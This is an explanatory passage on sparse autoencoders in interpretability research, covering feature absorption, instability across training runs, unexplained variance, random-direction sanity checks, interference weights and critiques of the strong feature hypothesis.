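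Absorption can occur without superposition, as it does here, where w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal. It requires a feature that appears only together with another, which most toy models lack because their features are independent. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains its first latents to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. The method works by imposing a hierarchy on the latents, which the network's own features may or may not share.

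### Different runs and missing activations

Autoencoders trained from different random seeds only partly agree on the directions they find, although they should agree if there is only one correct set. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues report, 94% of the latents from one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and others found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the useful information. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but they tend to lie in subspaces that also reappear. Different runs may therefore represent the same information with different axes, so a description of a single unstable latent may not apply to another run.

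Autoencoders also leave part of the activation unexplained. In the usual synthetic data, feature directions are all there is to find, but the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. For one layer of the larger Gemma 2 9B, Engels and others fitted the unexplained share with

0.186 + 2.708/(number of latents)^0.317

This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The fit levels off near 19%, although nobody has shown that this is a real limit. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford website, argues that some loss is unavoidable because training favors sparsity so strongly.

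The unexplained part of the activations can matter more than its share of the variance suggests. Marks and others built circuits out of latents to explain how a model performs particular tasks. When they removed the unexplained part of the activations that pass between layers, the model's behavior broke down.

### Do nearly random directions do as well?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) returned to synthetic data and tested four modern designs on a more crowded version, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. When all features were equally frequent, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (one recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%, nearly all of them the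 most frequent features.

This is a severe test because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference typically shifts a reading by about 0.45, while an active feature's value is about 1. But interference cannot be the whole explanation, since TopK found nearly every direction in the same data when the features were equally frequent.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, with some of the autoencoders' parts held at or near random values. If the standard evaluations measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, these restricted versions should do much worse than fully trained ones. On automated interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. The table shows the other results for one design, with 73,728 latents. The probing scores measure how well one or five latents identify a concept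 such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
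| Reading weights (the u) fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary autoencoders train lazily. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training (its final value was 0.86), while most directions were still close to where they started.

The result is more damaging to the evaluations than to the autoencoders. "Close" in the table means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A direction can meet this limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoder could still learn directions that matched features far better than chance. Directions fixed at random could not be trained this way, and they did clearly worse at editing. Training could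 still change when each of their latents became active, which is what the interpretability score measures.

Some other tests do distinguish learned directions from random ones. When Makelov and others tried to control how GPT-2 picks out a name in a sentence by editing a few latents, autoencoders with directions frozen at random did markedly worse than trained ones. Other evaluations can underrate good autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a test on synthetic data of an artificial "oracle" that represents a quarter of the true features exactly. Shi and colleagues report that one standard measure ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

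### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would need to know how the features affect one another to explain how a network computes, and superposition distorts the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by reinterpreting the ReLU output model. They treated WᵀW as a table of connections from each input feature to each output feature, rather than treating the model as one of storage.

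The model's task is to copy each feature to its own output, so only the connections on the diagonal are useful. But in the pentagon, each feature is also connected to the other four. That makes five useful connections and twenty that exist only because the directions overlap. Olah and colleagues call these twenty interference weights, which affect the outputs but don't help the network with its task.

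The purpose of each connection is known in a toy model but not in a language model. The note considers two ways to find out. One is to compare each weight with the weight the network would have if every feature had its own dimension, and the other is to remove the weight and see whether the loss rises. Both take too much computation for a large model, since 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

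Training a second model from a different seed is an easier way to get a clue about which weights are interference. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in the one-layer transformer of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which suggests that real networks have interference weights too.

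A second toy model shows that the even simpler approach of ignoring all small weights can discard useful ones. The model had to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for a fixed matrix A, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and many of its useful weights were no larger than its interference weights.

Olah and colleagues describe the note as informal and ask readers to place little confidence in it. If they are right, interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model at once. They say they developed attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt at a time, largely to avoid this problem.

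### Are features the right unit?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to edits that worked. Marks and others trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy on the group the classifier predicted least accurately from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents made no difference. Defenders can also cite LawrenceC's remark that at least one leading AI company uses variants of the method in production.

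Autoencoders have a weaker record when compared with simpler methods. Wu and others compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards a chosen concept, scoring each from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.89, a direction computed from labeled examples scored 0.24, and autoencoder latents scored 0.17. Later researchers improved the autoencoder result considerably by choosing the latents more carefully. Simple probes trained on labeled examples also detected known concepts better than autoencoders on average. An autoencoder's main advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, but Shi and colleagues found no measurement of how useful that is.

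Critics argue that usefulness does not show that the toy model's picture is correct. An autoencoder is built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, and it returns such a sum for any data. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and untrained ones with random weights.

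Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that methods of this kind may find features of the activations instead of the features the model uses. Braun and others found a possible example, in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for the area around one direction because the activations varied so much along it. Beyond the first token, replacing the activations along that direction barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder that was also trained to preserve the output used only two latents there.

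Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made a more basic objection in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but questioned the stronger hypothesis that a long enough list of directions, each with a meaning people can understand, would describe the whole computation. Smith thought researchers often planned their work as if this were true, though few defended it openly.

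Smith argues that some directions may have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter matches nothing in the program's input or output. Smith also argues that a network can follow a rule without storing it as a feature. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because of the way many small parts interact, with no direction that represents the rule. A longer list of latents can also be a worse explanation. If a network combines three colors with three shapes, six latents, one for each color and shape, describe how it works, and using nine latents for "red circle" and the other combinations obscures this.

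Smith later wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title. But Smith added that people still found autoencoders valuable as approximations for exploring and debugging models, though not as a way to find a model's true variables. Both sides can therefore be right, since a latent can be useful for detecting or editing something without being a unit of the network's computation.

### What would decide between them

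The most direct evidence would come from a trained network whose features researchers already know, and networks trained on board games come closest to this. Karvonen and others trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned chess from game records, then checked whether individual latents matched facts about the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage of these facts, compared with 0.11 on a transformer with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes. The autoencoders found structure that the network had learned, but they missed much of it. The list of facts may also be incomplete, because the network may use features that nobody has named.

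In a language model, researchers could test whether latents predict the effects of changes to the network. A preliminary Anthropic report from May 2026 describes a small test of this kind. A language model had to work out which of three to five similar latents would steer the response to a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.46 when given the texts that most activated each latent. Adding information about the latents' connections to later layers improved the score to 0.38, which is still closer to random guessing than to perfect.

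A stronger test would repeat such predictions with randomly chosen directions that rebuild the activations equally well, and would measure how much each prediction relies on the unexplained part of the activations. If the learned directions predicted the effects of new interventions much better, while relying little on the unexplained part, that would be good evidence that the network computes with something like those directions. If random directions did equally well, Apollo Research's warning would better describe what autoencoders find.
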